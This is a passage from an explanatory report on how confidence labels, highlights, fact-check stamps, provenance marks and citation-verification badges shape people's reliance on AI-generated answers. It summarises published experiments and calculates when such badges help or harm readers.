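Sometimes the green line in the scriptwriter's answer will sit under a quotation that misrepresents its source. A few researchers have measured how such mistakes affect people's judgement by attaching misleading confidence labels to an AI system's answers, or highlighting text in answers they knew to be wrong. None tested citations, and most of their participants had no source to open, so the results apply best to readers who decide without checking.

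### Confidence labels that point the wrong way

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people to solve 20 fairly hard logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People first answered alone, then saw an AI system's suggestion, labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The "AI" was a script that got ten of the puzzles (50 per cent) right, compared with about 26 per cent for people working alone in a pilot.

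On eight puzzles, the label showed high confidence for a right suggestion and low confidence for a wrong one. On seven, it showed low confidence for a right suggestion and high confidence for a wrong one, and on the remaining five it read "medium". Fregosi and colleagues call the first group "calibrated", but they varied something closer to discrimination, because the labels either separated right suggestions from wrong ones or did the reverse.

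The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when the labels matched the advice, but by only 2 points when the labels were reversed. Both kinds of misleading label lowered accuracy. Fregosi and colleagues report these two effects as odds ratios, and the last column below roughly converts them into shares of people.

| Person's first answer | AI's suggestion | Confidence label | Odds measure | Finished with a wrong answer |
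|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Low | 0.14 | About 1 in 8 |
| Right | Wrong | High | 0.46 | Just under a third |
| Wrong | Right | High | 0.54 | A little over a third |
| Wrong | Right | Low | 6.29 | About 6 in 7 |

People probably missed more correct answers because right advice was hesitant than because wrong advice was confident, since most started with a wrong answer and needed the help. Someone reading citations usually has no answer of their own to start from, so the balance could be different for them. But as the last row shows, a red badge on a good citation can also do harm.

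Everyone solved the same puzzles in the same order, so each label was tied to particular puzzles, and some of the gap between 20 points and 2 may come from the puzzles themselves. People were least likely to abandon a right answer when the label was "medium" rather than "low", which is odd if only the labels affected their choices. Nobody received advice without a label, so the experiment can't show whether unreliable labels are worse than none.

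People also rated how useful each suggestion was, from 1 to 4. High-confidence suggestions averaged 2.48 and low-confidence ones 1.87, while suggestions with suitable and reversed labels averaged nearly the same, at 2.21 and 2.09. A developer who asked users which advice had helped them would mostly learn which advice had been presented with high confidence.

### When every score is too high

A system can also consistently overstate its confidence. Researchers tested this in 2024 in two online experiments, in which 252 people decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. The AI system advising them was right 70 per cent of the time, and its stated confidence averaged 60, 70 or 80 per cent, depending on the group. Participants practised on ten photographs and then judged 30 more.

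Participants in the first experiment did not learn the right answers during the experiment. One group used a system that overstated its confidence by ten points, and only 26 per cent of them recognised it as overconfident. This group accepted the system's wrong advice 41 per cent of the time, compared with 28 per cent for people whose system stated its confidence correctly.

In the second experiment, the researchers told people at the start whether their system was overconfident, underconfident or about right, and gave them the correct answers during the practice round. Most people could now identify the problem, and acceptance of the overconfident system's wrong advice fell to 32 per cent. But people also used its correct advice less. The share of correct suggestions that did not change a person's answer rose from 73 to 80 per cent. That share seems to include photographs on which the person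 already agreed with the system, so the rise is more informative than the level. The two changes roughly cancelled out, and the overconfident system's advice improved people's accuracy by 8 points, not measurably different from the first experiment. People with the well-calibrated system gained 12.5 points.

The warning made people distrust the system's predictions as well as its confidence scores, though the predictions were as accurate as those everyone else saw. Someone who knows a system is overconfident has a reason to discount all its advice but can't tell which pieces are wrong. A notice that green badges are less reliable than they look would probably have the same effect.

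An AI system that appeared more confident than it should have been sometimes made people more accurate, according to work by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) that Fregosi and colleagues cite. If people tend to ignore good advice, this is compatible with findings that overstated confidence does harm. Pushing people to accept more advice would then help as long as most of it is right, but they would also accept more wrong advice.

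### Highlights on wrong answers

Nguyen and colleagues tested highlights that show only which facts in the model's reasoning came from the question, not whether the answer is correct. Sixty-three students each judged ten answers to arithmetic or reading questions, with two minutes for each. Half the answers in the pool were wrong. Some students saw highlights on every answer, and the others saw the same text without them.

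| | Without highlights | With highlights |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 79% | 84% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 28% | 45% |
| Average time per answer | 62 seconds | 47 seconds |

Highlights made students quicker, more likely to accept answers, and worse at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap between the share of right answers they accepted and the share of wrong answers they accepted shrank from 51 percentage points to 39.

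One of the wrong answers that fooled people was about a football report. Asked how many field goals Garrett Hartley had kicked in the fourth quarter, the model highlighted kicks from 46 and 19 yards and answered "two". The highlighted facts were accurate, but the model had missed a 37-yard kick that ended the game. In another case, it highlighted the right numbers but multiplied 17 by 241 to get 4,100 instead of 4,097.

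The scoring may exaggerate the effect. When a student ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues scored the answer as if the student had judged it wrong. Students without highlights were slower, so they probably ran out of time more often. If they did, the scoring would have raised their accuracy on wrong answers and lowered it on right ones, both in the same direction as the reported results.

Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still raise people's accuracy in ordinary use, because models are right much more often than half the time. Their formula weights the two kinds of judgement by the model's accuracy, *M*:

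people's accuracy = *M* × (share of right answers accepted) + (1 − *M*) × (share of wrong answers rejected)

Based on the students' figures, highlights help people judge more answers correctly once the model is right more than about 75 per cent of the time. If the model were right 90 per cent of the time, people would judge 81.5 per cent of answers correctly with highlights and 78.2 per cent without. But of the ten wrong answers in every 100, they would accept 4.5 with highlights and 2.8 without. At these rates, highlights do more harm than good if accepting a wrong answer is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right one, which it surely is for a court filing.

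Written explanations can have a similar effect. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), explanations written by a language model helped people check AI-generated answers faster, but also made them rely on the answers more and notice fewer of the wrong ones.

### Why readers seldom notice a bad badge

People can learn that an AI system is unreliable if someone tells them each time it is wrong. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discuss five of them with an adviser. In most of the experiments, the adviser was a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. The adviser was always right for some people and always wrong for others.

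When people learned the correct answer after each conversation, they followed the always-right adviser 67 per cent of the time and the always-wrong one 21 per cent. Without feedback, they followed the always-right adviser 38 per cent of the time and the always-wrong one 48 per cent, and Jones and colleagues treat the two as equally persuasive in that case. People tended to rely heavily on the adviser from the start, and relied on it less only when they had evidence of errors.

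Even feedback did not fully protect people from trusting an unreliable adviser. In the first experiment, the adviser was wrong four times in a row, and people saw the correct answer each time. It still persuaded 61 per cent of them on a fifth question, which they were already unsure about. They knew the adviser's record, since they rated how often it was wrong at 5.6 on a scale from 1 to 7.

An adviser that argues its case for up to five minutes is much more persuasive than a coloured line. But Jones and colleagues also tested a bare statement of which answer was correct, which is closer to a badge. The statement persuaded fewer people than a conversation did, although the adviser's track record mattered about as much in both cases.

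Most people who use AI systems get little of this feedback. Jones and colleagues point out that people usually ask about things they don't know, so they have trouble spotting errors. Even when things turn out badly, the advice may be only one of several possible causes.

Without feedback, people judge an adviser largely by whether it agrees with them. *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) reports an experiment in which people's stated trust in their advisers depended on how often the advisers agreed with them, not how often they were right. Their confidence in individual answers did respond somewhat to both. On this evidence, a reader would think well of a verifier that marks familiar claims green, and might think a deserved red badge on a popular statistic was a mistake.

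The reader's own opinion may not be an independent test of the badge either. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *As Confidence Aligns* that people's confidence in their own judgements moves towards the confidence the AI system expresses. If badges have the same influence, a reader who sees a green line will feel surer of the claim and can easily take that feeling as confirmation of the badge.

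*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) provides the best evidence that people can correct for a faulty scale. Two hundred people watched short animations of coloured dots, saw which colour an AI system had picked as the most common, and judged whether it was right. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the system's confidence score was the only useful clue. After each of the 50 rounds, people learned whether they had judged correctly.

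People using an overconfident system accepted 62 per cent of its wrong answers in the first ten rounds and 19 per cent in the last ten, when they also accepted 92 per cent of its right answers. They had learned to require a higher confidence score. In another group, whose system was more confident when it was wrong, 44 per cent never learned to use the scores well, compared with fewer than 15 per cent in each of the other groups. So readers could probably learn to use the invented badge C from earlier, which ranked citations correctly but gave them the wrong numbers, if they got prompt feedback. Many would not learn to use a badge that gave higher scores to less reliable citations.

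These scores were also unusually easy to learn from, since someone using them perfectly could have been right 97 per cent of the time. The city-photograph system's scores, by contrast, all stayed within 15 points of their average, and people had only ten rounds of feedback. These differences may explain why learning worked so much better in one experiment than in the other. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing.

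Readers of cited answers mostly have to get feedback on the badges by opening sources themselves. With the example verifier and a careful assistant, about one green badge in 44 is wrong, so a reader who opens one green citation in 20 will see about 875 green badges, on average, for each wrong one they discover. If the assistant becomes careless and one green badge in 12 is wrong, the reader will still see about 240 for each discovery. The reader would need several such discoveries to notice that the rate had changed, and would then know only that green badges were failing more often, not which ones were wrong.

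### When a fallible badge still helps

A badge that readers can't easily catch out may still leave them better off than no badge. Whether it does depends on four quantities:

- *s*, the share of unsupported citations that the verifier flags
- *f*, the chance that the reader checks a flagged citation
- *g*, the chance that the reader checks a green one
- *c*, the chance that the same reader would check a citation if there were no badges

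Assume for now that a check always exposes an unsupported citation and that the reader accepts everything unchecked. Without badges, the reader catches a share *c* of the unsupported citations. With badges, the reader catches *s*·*f* of them under red and (1 − *s*)·*g* under green. Badges therefore reduce the number of accepted errors only if

*s*·*f* + (1 − *s*)·*g* > *c*

Suppose the verifier flags 80 per cent of unsupported citations, and the reader checks 90 per cent of the flagged citations and 5 per cent of the green ones. Of every 100 unsupported citations, the reader checks 73 (72 flagged and 1 green) and accepts the other 27, 19 of which have green badges. This is much better for a reader who used to check 30 per cent of citations and so accepted 70 unsupported ones, but worse for one who used to check 80 per cent and accepted only 20.

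The break-even point depends a good deal on the verifier and the reader's patience. The table uses catch rates from the section on accuracy and assumes throughout that the reader checks 5 per cent of green citations.

| Verifier | Unsupported citations flagged | Flagged citations checked | Badges help readers who used to check less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 80% | 90% | 73% |
| Lenient | 67% | 90% | 62% |
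| Strict, patient reader | 90% | 90% | 82% |
| Strict, reader tired of false alarms | 90% | 50% | 46% |
| Threshold set on easy errors, used on hard ones | 37% | 90% | 36% |

A strict verifier is the best choice only while readers keep responding to it. If its false alarms lead them to check fewer than about 68 per cent of red badges, they would catch more errors with the lenient verifier, checking its red badges as often as they used to. The last row uses the 37 per cent of harder errors that Goo and colleagues' threshold caught. At that rate, even someone who used to check two citations in five would catch fewer errors than before.

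For the reader who used to check 80 per cent of citations, the example verifier would have to flag at least 88 per cent of the unsupported ones to do no harm. The reader could instead avoid the harm by still opening 40 per cent of the citations with green badges. No verifier can help someone who used to check more than 90 per cent of all citations and now checks only 90 per cent of those with red badges and fewer of those with green.

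The left side of the condition is how often readers check bad claims when badges are present, and experiments can measure that without knowing *s*, *f* or *g*. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares several ways of displaying a language model's uncertainty. When the display marked uncertainty on the individual relations stated in an answer, people clicked links for 20 per cent of wrong answers and 12 per cent of right ones, and searched the web for 34 per cent of wrong answers and 16 per cent of right ones. With no uncertainty display, the difference between wrong and right answers was not significant. The display did direct people's checks, but 0.20 and 0.34 are far below 0.73. Without any badge, Kim and colleagues' participants opened a source for about a quarter of wrong answers. The tasks were too different for a proper comparison, but the benefit of real badges may be much smaller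 than in the worked example.

Averages can also mislead here, because Yazan and colleagues found that most people check either always or never. Suppose there are two equally large groups, one that always checks and one that never does. Without badges, they accept 50 of every 100 unsupported citations overall. If badges make everyone behave like the reader in the example, the figure drops to 27. But if the people who never check ignore even the red badges, and only the people who always checked start behaving like that reader, it rises to about 64. This could easily happen if badges appeal most to people who were already careful.

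### What the condition leaves out

The condition assumes that a reader who doesn't check a claim accepts it whatever its badge. But readers reject some claims because they look wrong, and the experiments with misleading cues suggest that favourable cues make them less likely to do so. Suppose readers without badges reject a fifth of the unsupported claims they don't check, and readers with badges accept all of them. The break-even point in the main example then falls from 73 to 66 per cent. Readers may also drop some red claims without opening the source. Dropping an unsupported claim prevents an error just as checking would, so *f* should include it, but readers will also drop some good claims this way.

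The condition doesn't count those losses. With the example verifier and the careful assistant, 45 of the 125 red badges are false alarms. Checking those 45 citations wastes some of the reader's time, but deleting them removes good citations. Participants in Fregosi and colleagues' study seldom accepted correct advice that came with low confidence, so readers may often delete good citations when the source is hard to open.

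Readers' checks also miss errors, as they often did for Kim and colleagues' participants. If checks miss errors equally often under both colours, the break-even point doesn't change, although readers accept more errors with or without badges. Badges look better if the errors that the verifier misses are also the hardest for a person to see. Suppose a check exposes 90 per cent of the errors that the verifier would flag and 40 per cent of those it would miss. The break-even point then rises from 73 to about 82 per cent, because a careful reader would have overlooked many of the errors under green badges anyway. Badges look worse if the verifier misses errors that a person would spot at once, such as reliance on a source that is obviously a joke.

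Some errors do more harm than others. A verifier that compares wording will catch an invented quotation but pass a real one used to support the wrong conclusion. The second error may do more harm because readers are less likely to notice it at a glance. If each error the verifier misses does three times as much harm as each one it flags, badges in the main example help only readers who checked less than 54 per cent of citations before badges were introduced.

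The largest omission from this comparison is time, which favours badges. Among 1,000 citations from the careful assistant, the reader who used to check 80 per cent opened 800 sources. With badges, the same reader opens about 156 and accepts seven more errors. That saves roughly 92 checks for each extra error, which is worthwhile for background notes but not for a drug dose. A reader who used the saved time to keep opening 800 sources, starting with all 125 red ones and choosing the rest at random from the green, would accept about 5 unsupported citations, compared with 20 without badges.

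## What do fact-check labels and source ratings show?

In the calculations so far, every citation has either a green badge or a red one. Real interfaces also leave some claims unmarked, and readers have to guess why. The best evidence on how they guess comes from news and social media, where platforms and researchers have put warnings, ratings and marks of origin on only some items.

### The implied truth effect

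After the 2016 US election, Facebook began marking some false stories "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers". The fact-checkers could examine only a fraction of posts, so an unmarked story might have passed a check or never been checked. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues showed in *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020) that many people assume unmarked stories have passed. As a result, warnings on some false headlines make the unmarked ones seem more accurate.

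In the first study, 5,271 Americans recruited online rated the accuracy of 24 headlines, half of them false. One group saw no warnings, and the other saw a "Disputed" warning on six of the 12 false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of false headlines from 0.220 to 0.187. In the group that saw warnings, the average rose for headlines without one, from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. These changes are small, perhaps because the warning was easy to overlook.

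In the second study, 1,568 people who were willing to share political news said whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines. One group saw a conspicuous red "FALSE" stamp across the picture on 12 of the 16 false headlines. Another group also saw a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true ones. Everyone read beforehand that the fact-checking site Snopes had checked 75 per cent of the headlines, and both groups that saw stamps also read what a missing stamp meant.

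| Share of headlines people would consider sharing | No stamps | "FALSE" only | "FALSE" and "TRUE" |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, leaving a headline unstamped increased sharing about as much as a "TRUE" stamp did in the group that saw both. Adding "TRUE" stamps removed the effect of a missing stamp and slightly reversed it. This fits people's explanations, in which 38 per cent of the group with only "FALSE" stamps thought that unstamped headlines had passed a check, compared with 16 per cent of the group with both.

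That assumption is more reasonable than it looks. Suppose a share *t* of headlines is true, and a fact-checker examines any given headline with probability *k*. The checker puts a warning on a share *s* of the false headlines it examines and, by mistake, on a share *w* of the true ones. Bayes' rule then gives the chance that a headline without a warning is true:

P(true | no warning) = *t*(1 − *kw*) / [*t*(1 − *kw*) + (1 − *t*)(1 − *ks*)]

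The chance that an unstamped headline is true is higher than *t*, the share of all headlines that are true, whenever the checker flags false headlines more often than true ones. In the second study, half the headlines were true (*t* = 0.5), and the checker stamped three quarters of the false ones (*k* = 0.75) and none of the true ones. Of the 20 unstamped headlines, 16 were true, so the chance was 80 per cent. People were right to trust unstamped headlines more on average, but they also trusted the four false ones more as a result. When true headlines are also stamped "TRUE", only unexamined headlines lack a stamp, and the chance falls back to 50 per cent.

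Warnings can therefore do more harm than good if too few false items carry them. Pennycook and colleagues put the break-even point at about a third of false headlines. It is 32 per cent when calculated from their sharing figures, but only about 21 per cent when calculated from the ratings in their first study. The verifiers in the earlier examples flag between 37 and 90 per cent of unsupported citations, so they would all exceed both thresholds if readers responded in the same way, though the weakest would only just exceed the higher one.

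It is less clear that the "TRUE" stamp would solve the problem with citation badges, because every stamp in the study was correct. A verifier would put a green badge on any error it missed, and in Patterson and Kunar's mammogram experiments a verdict on every image led people to miss more cancers than warnings alone did. The findings are compatible, because positive marks protect readers from trusting items that nobody examined but make them more likely to trust items that the checker examined and got wrong. An automated verifier skips some claims and misses some errors, so the value of its green badges depends on how many of each there are. The stamps also made people less willing to share true headlines that had no stamp, from 41 to 35 per cent.

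### Ratings for whole publications

A source rating applies to a publisher rather than to individual claims. NewsGuard, a browser extension, puts a shield beside links in search results and social media feeds. Its journalists score each news site from 0 to 100 on nine criteria, such as whether it corrects errors and discloses its owners. Sites that score 60 or more get a green shield, and those that score lower get a red one. Grey shields mark sites whose users write the content, such as Wikipedia, and gold shields mark satire.

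Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, tested the extension in people's own browsers in the summer of 2020. They encouraged a randomly chosen group to install it, surveyed 3,337 people and collected browsing records from 968 of them. Over three to four weeks, the shields made no detectable difference to how much news people read from unreliable sites, their trust in the media, or their belief in ten widely circulated claims about Covid-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement, six of them false. The estimated effects on reading were all below 0.08 of a standard deviation, and those on belief below 0.03. The paper gives conflicting figures for how many of the encouraged group installed the extension (95 per cent in one place, about 57 in another), but even the lower figure would imply only small effects on those who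 did.

Most participants had little room to improve. More than 65 per cent had visited no unreliable news site in the weeks before the experiment, and the average score of the sites people read was 87.6. Among the tenth of participants who read the least reliable news, the average score rose by 5.4 per cent while the shields worked and by 8.6 per cent in the two weeks after the free version ended and the shields stopped being informative. Aslett and colleagues suggest that these people had learned which sites to avoid, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, and it covered about a hundred people.

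Citation badges have more errors to flag, because unsupported citations were far more common in the audits described earlier than unreliable news was in what these people saw. But a publisher rating would miss most of those errors. In the scriptwriter's answer, the newspaper might well deserve a green shield even though the quotation attributed to it deserves its red underline. An interface that showed both would need to make clear that green applies to the newspaper and red to the quotation.

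### When a language model checks the facts

In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT 3.5 whether each of 40 political headlines was likely to be true. The model had no web access, and some headlines were about events that were probably not in its training data.

| | Judged false | Unsure | Judged true |
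|---|---|---|---|
| 20 true headlines | 4 | 13 | 3 |
| 20 false headlines | 18 | 2 | 0 |

The researchers then recruited 2,159 Americans. Some said whether they believed each headline, and others said whether they would share it. A control group saw only the headlines, a second group saw ChatGPT's answer under each one, and a third could click to reveal it.

ChatGPT's answers did not make people better at telling true headlines from false. When the answers were always visible, the gap between the share of true headlines and the share of false headlines that people believed shrank by 4.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Belief fell significantly, by 12.8 points, for true headlines that ChatGPT wrongly judged false, and rose significantly, by 9.1 points, for false headlines it was unsure about. The second figure comes from only two headlines, and its margin of error runs from about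 2 to 16 points. People became 11 points more willing to share true headlines that ChatGPT had judged correctly, but also 10 points more willing to share false ones it was unsure about.

"Unsure" was a favourable sign in this set, because 13 of the 15 headlines that received it were true. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reanalysed the data and, like the original researchers, counted every "unsure" as an error, which puts ChatGPT's accuracy at 52 per cent. This scoring hides how useful the verdict could have been to a reader who knew the pattern. Participants didn't know it and had only phrases such as "It is possible that", which can easily sound like a mild endorsement.

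A fourth group saw fact-checks written by people, and the gap between belief in true and false headlines widened by 18 points. This is weak evidence that people respond better to human checkers, because participants did not know that people had written the fact-checks, and DeVerna and colleagues collected this group's data a year after the rest. The human fact-checks were also all correct and began with a plain verdict, so accuracy and clarity could explain the whole difference.

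In the group that could choose whether to see fact-checks, about half the people opened nearly all of them and the rest opened only a handful. Yazan and colleagues found a similar split with web searches. People who opened a fact-check were more likely to believe a false headline, even when ChatGPT had correctly labeled it false. They may have been looking for confirmation of stories they already believed, so this is weak evidence about the effect of the fact-checks.

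ChatGPT 3.5 is old, and newer systems do better on average. *On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information* (He, Horne and Nevo, 2026) reports an experiment in which 705 Americans rated their trust in political headlines, questioned a chatbot about them and rated them again. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.1 and could search the web. Trust in false headlines fell and trust in true ones rose, even when the researchers had set the chatbot to favour the other side of politics. Some of the change may have come from seeing the headlines again. But incorrect and inconclusive answers also changed people's trust significantly. A better model gives fewer wrong verdicts without making readers any better at resisting the ones it still gives.

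Good verdicts also don't necessarily teach people to judge claims on their own. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) found that conversations with GPT-4o, aided by a Google search, reduced belief in misinformation but left people no better at spotting it later.

### Marks of origin

Labels such as "AI-generated" describe how an item was made, so an accurate label can appear with either a true or a false claim. People use them to judge truth anyway. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 1,354 people 24 social media posts, which paired true and false claims with photographs and AI-generated images. A control group saw no labels, a second group saw a label on every AI-generated image, and a third group saw labels that were wrong for one in three posts.

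With labels, people correctly rejected 84.9 per cent of false claims that came with AI images, compared with 82.1 per cent without labels. But people shown labels also believed fewer true claims that came with AI images, and more false claims that came with ordinary photographs. Overall, they were very slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels. People followed the labels even when the labels were wrong.

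The extra belief in false claims with unlabelled photographs looks like the implied truth effect, although the labels had nothing to do with truth. But Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Altay and Gilardi found no such spillover when they put AI labels on headlines. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a representative British sample, the label lowered the perceived accuracy of the labelled text but had limited effects beyond that.

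A label's effect also depends on what people believe about the items around it. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues with identical Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Calling a profile AI-written reduced trust only if participants thought the set mixed human-written and AI-written profiles.

The closest parallel to "could not check" comes from *provenance* marks, which record where an image came from and how people have edited it. Under the C2PA standard, editing software adds a signed entry to the file at each step. The record is "normal" if the chain of entries is intact, "invalid" if someone has tampered with it, and "incomplete" if someone used software that does not support the standard, which people often do without meaning to deceive.

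Feng, Ritchie and colleagues (2023), in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*, had 595 people in the US and UK rate nine images and videos before and after seeing provenance marks. About half the participants saw "normal", "incomplete" and "invalid" marks, and the rest saw only "normal" ones. Trust in a genuine news photograph fell by about half a point on a five-point scale when its mark read "incomplete" instead of "normal". Trust in another fell by 1.1 points when its mark read "invalid". Trust in items with "normal" marks rose by 0.08 points when "incomplete" or "invalid" marks appeared elsewhere in the feed.

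Feng and colleagues deliberately did not explain the three states, because platforms often introduce labels without explanation. Participants rated their understanding of the marks at 4.1 out of 5. But one participant could not tell whether "invalid" "meant it failed a check or the check produced an invalid result", and another suggested replacing "incomplete credentials" with "unreliable source". Printing the name of the state beside the icon made no measurable difference.

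### What a blank citation could mean

Anyone who moves between citation tools faces the same confusion, because a missing mark means different things in different tools. In Google Cloud's service, a sentence may have no citation because it asserts nothing that needs one or because it failed the check. In LexisNexis's tool, an unflagged case has passed the check, meaning that the software found it. In Story Assistant, the underlines cover only quotations, and the sentences around them are unmarked because the verifier never examined them.

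An invented example shows what readers lose when an interface merges these. An assistant produces 1,000 citations, of which 100 are unsupported. The verifier cannot open 200 of the sources, perhaps because of paywalls, and unsupported citations are as common among those as among the rest. For the other 800, it catches 80 per cent of unsupported citations and wrongly flags 5 per cent of good ones, as in the earlier example.

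| Result | Citations | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 100 | 64 (64%) |
| Checked and passed | 700 | 16 (2.3%) |
| Could not check | 200 | 20 (10%) |

If the interface marks only the flagged citations, 900 are left unmarked, and 4 per cent of those are unsupported. A reader who checked 200 of them at random would find about 8 unsupported citations. If the interface also marked the 200 that the software could not check, a reader who checked those instead would find up to 20. Adding this mark takes the developer almost no extra work, because the software already detects which sources it failed to open. Its value depends on the reader having better access than the software, which a subscriber might have and a member of the public might not.

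Choosing the wording of that mark is harder. "Incomplete" made people doubt a genuine photograph, while "unsure" made them believe false headlines. People may have judged each mark against the others they saw. Most of Feng and colleagues' marks were normal, so "incomplete" looked bad, whereas more than half of ChatGPT's verdicts were "false", so "unsure" looked good. This explanation is a guess, but it fits the Airbnb result. It suggests that in a citation tool where most badges are green, readers would treat "could not check" as a mild warning and drop good citations to paywalled sources. A mark that gave the reason, such as "source behind a paywall, not compared", might prevent some of this, but the provenance and headline experiments did not test such wording.

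Sentences with nothing to check could be left without a badge, as long as every other sentence has one. As a rough precedent, NewsGuard uses a grey shield to distinguish sites that its ratings do not suit from sites that fail.

### From headlines to citations

Political loyalty interferes with labels less than one might expect, which weakens the most obvious reason to doubt that findings about headlines apply to citations. In Pennycook and colleagues' second study, the "FALSE" stamp reduced sharing of false headlines that favoured a person's own party from 34 to 17 per cent, a larger drop than for those that favoured the other party (26 to 15 per cent). *Fact checks work* (Reynolds, 2024) describes a study in which warnings reduced belief in misinformation even among people who distrusted fact-checkers. In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?* (2024), warnings attributed to AI worked slightly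 better than those attributed to other sources, and they worked across the political spectrum.

Human fact-checking and automated citation verification differ more in speed and coverage. A leaked email from 2017 suggested that Facebook took over three days to mark a story after fact-checkers had disputed it, and most false stories probably never got a mark. A citation verifier can examine nearly every claim before the reader sees the answer. Fewer unmarked claims will be unexamined, so the original form of the implied truth effect should be weaker. A larger share of the problem will be errors that the verifier examined and passed.

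The headlines in these experiments also came with no source to open, so people couldn't check them the way a reader can check a cited answer. On the other hand, the false headlines were outright fabrications, and most people doubted them without any help. An unsupported citation usually looks just like a supported one, so a reader who doesn't open the source has less to judge it by apart from the badge.

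The experiments also used sets in which half the headlines were false. In the second study, the absence of a stamp raised the chance that a headline was true from 50 to 80 per cent. If 90 per cent of citations are supported to begin with, passing the example verifier's check can raise the chance that a citation is supported only to 97.7 per cent. So small a change might barely show up in a questionnaire about trust, but it would still be enough to make the scriptwriter skip the one-minute check, as in the earlier calculation.

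## Is it better to show the verdict or the evidence?

Before a verifier turns a line green, it finds a passage to compare with the claim. An interface can show the scriptwriter the colour, the passage or both, and can add a written explanation of how the software got from the passage to the colour. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 compared such displays. In most of them, people judged an AI system's statements against real documents or web pages, which is closer to checking citations than rating headlines is.

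### Nine displays, tested on doubtful sentences

The fullest comparison is Google DeepMind's *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users and had trained raters decide whether each was accurate. They also built a verifier that splits a sentence into claims, searches the web, picks out quotations, writes its reasoning about each claim and gives a verdict. They ran it 50 times per sentence, took the majority verdict, and used the share of usable runs that agreed with it as the verifier's confidence. The verdict was on whether the sentence was true, as far as web sources could settle that, not whether one cited document supported it.

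The verifier judged 87.7 per cent of the sentences correctly, and people recruited online judged 75.1 per cent correctly. But on the 280 sentences where the verifier's confidence was 62 per cent or lower, it was right only 60.5 per cent of the time, and people did better. The comparison of displays covers only these 280 sentences, about 15 per cent of the set. A developer would most want a person to check these sentences, but they are far from typical.

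Ten groups, averaging 72 people each, judged the sentences. One group had no help from the verifier, and the other nine each saw a different selection of its output. The table gives the share of correct judgements for five of the ten.

| What people saw | Verifier right | Verifier wrong | All 280 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the verifier | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
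| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | About 45% | 69.8% |
| Two opposing cases | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

(The 45 per cent follows from the other two figures in its row. Jain and colleagues also give the unaided average as 69.3 per cent in one place, but only 67.3 fits their breakdown.)

Quotations raised accuracy by 8 points when the verifier was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. Adding the verifier's reasoning and verdicts nearly doubled the benefit when it was right, but when it was wrong, people did about 16 points worse than those with no help. Adding a confidence score to this display changed little.

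The estimates imply that when the verifier was wrong, showing only its verdict, the display most like a badge, lowered accuracy by 4 to 8 points, which was not statistically significant. Showing the verdict with a confidence score lowered accuracy by about 9 points, which was significant. The experiment provides little evidence that a verdict alone is safer than a verdict with a score.

People over-relied on the displays even though every one warned that the information could mislead, and the verdicts had the words "could be incorrect" beside them. In a further test, Jain and colleagues offered a bonus equal to an hour's pay for 80 per cent accuracy. With the bonus, unaided people's accuracy on the sentences that the verifier got wrong rose from 61 to 67 per cent, but people who were offered the same bonus and saw the reasoning and verdicts still did much worse on those sentences.

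The evidence that the fuller displays did harm is stronger than the evidence that quotations helped. Quotations were the only one of nine displays to beat working unaided, and with nine comparisons, a result that strong would occur by chance perhaps one time in five. On overall accuracy, quotations also did not clearly beat the display with reasoning and verdicts. The analysis does not separate wrong verdicts that gave false reassurance from those that raised a false alarm.

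Jain and colleagues also point out that the verifier may have found good quotations and then drawn the wrong conclusion from them. If so, the quotations did no harm partly because they contained the right answer, and quotations from a verifier with a poor search engine might do worse.

The advantage of quotations also faded with practice. In a later round, the participants came from the same pool but had done more fact-checking. Without help, they judged 74.1 per cent of the 280 sentences correctly. Quotations no longer made a significant difference, and the full display, with reasoning, verdicts and confidence, lowered accuracy to 70.0 per cent. Someone who checks citations every week is more like these people than like the first-time participants, so a display that helps in a short trial could later make their checking less accurate.

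### How accurate a verifier has to be before its verdict helps

On doubtful sentences, showing the verdict gains about as much when it is right as it loses when it is wrong. On easier sentences the verdict would be right more often. If *M* is the share of verdicts that are right, and people's accuracy in the two situations stayed as in the table, then

accuracy with quotations only = 0.793*M* + 0.64(1 − *M*)

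accuracy with reasoning and verdicts = 0.86*M* + 0.45(1 − *M*)

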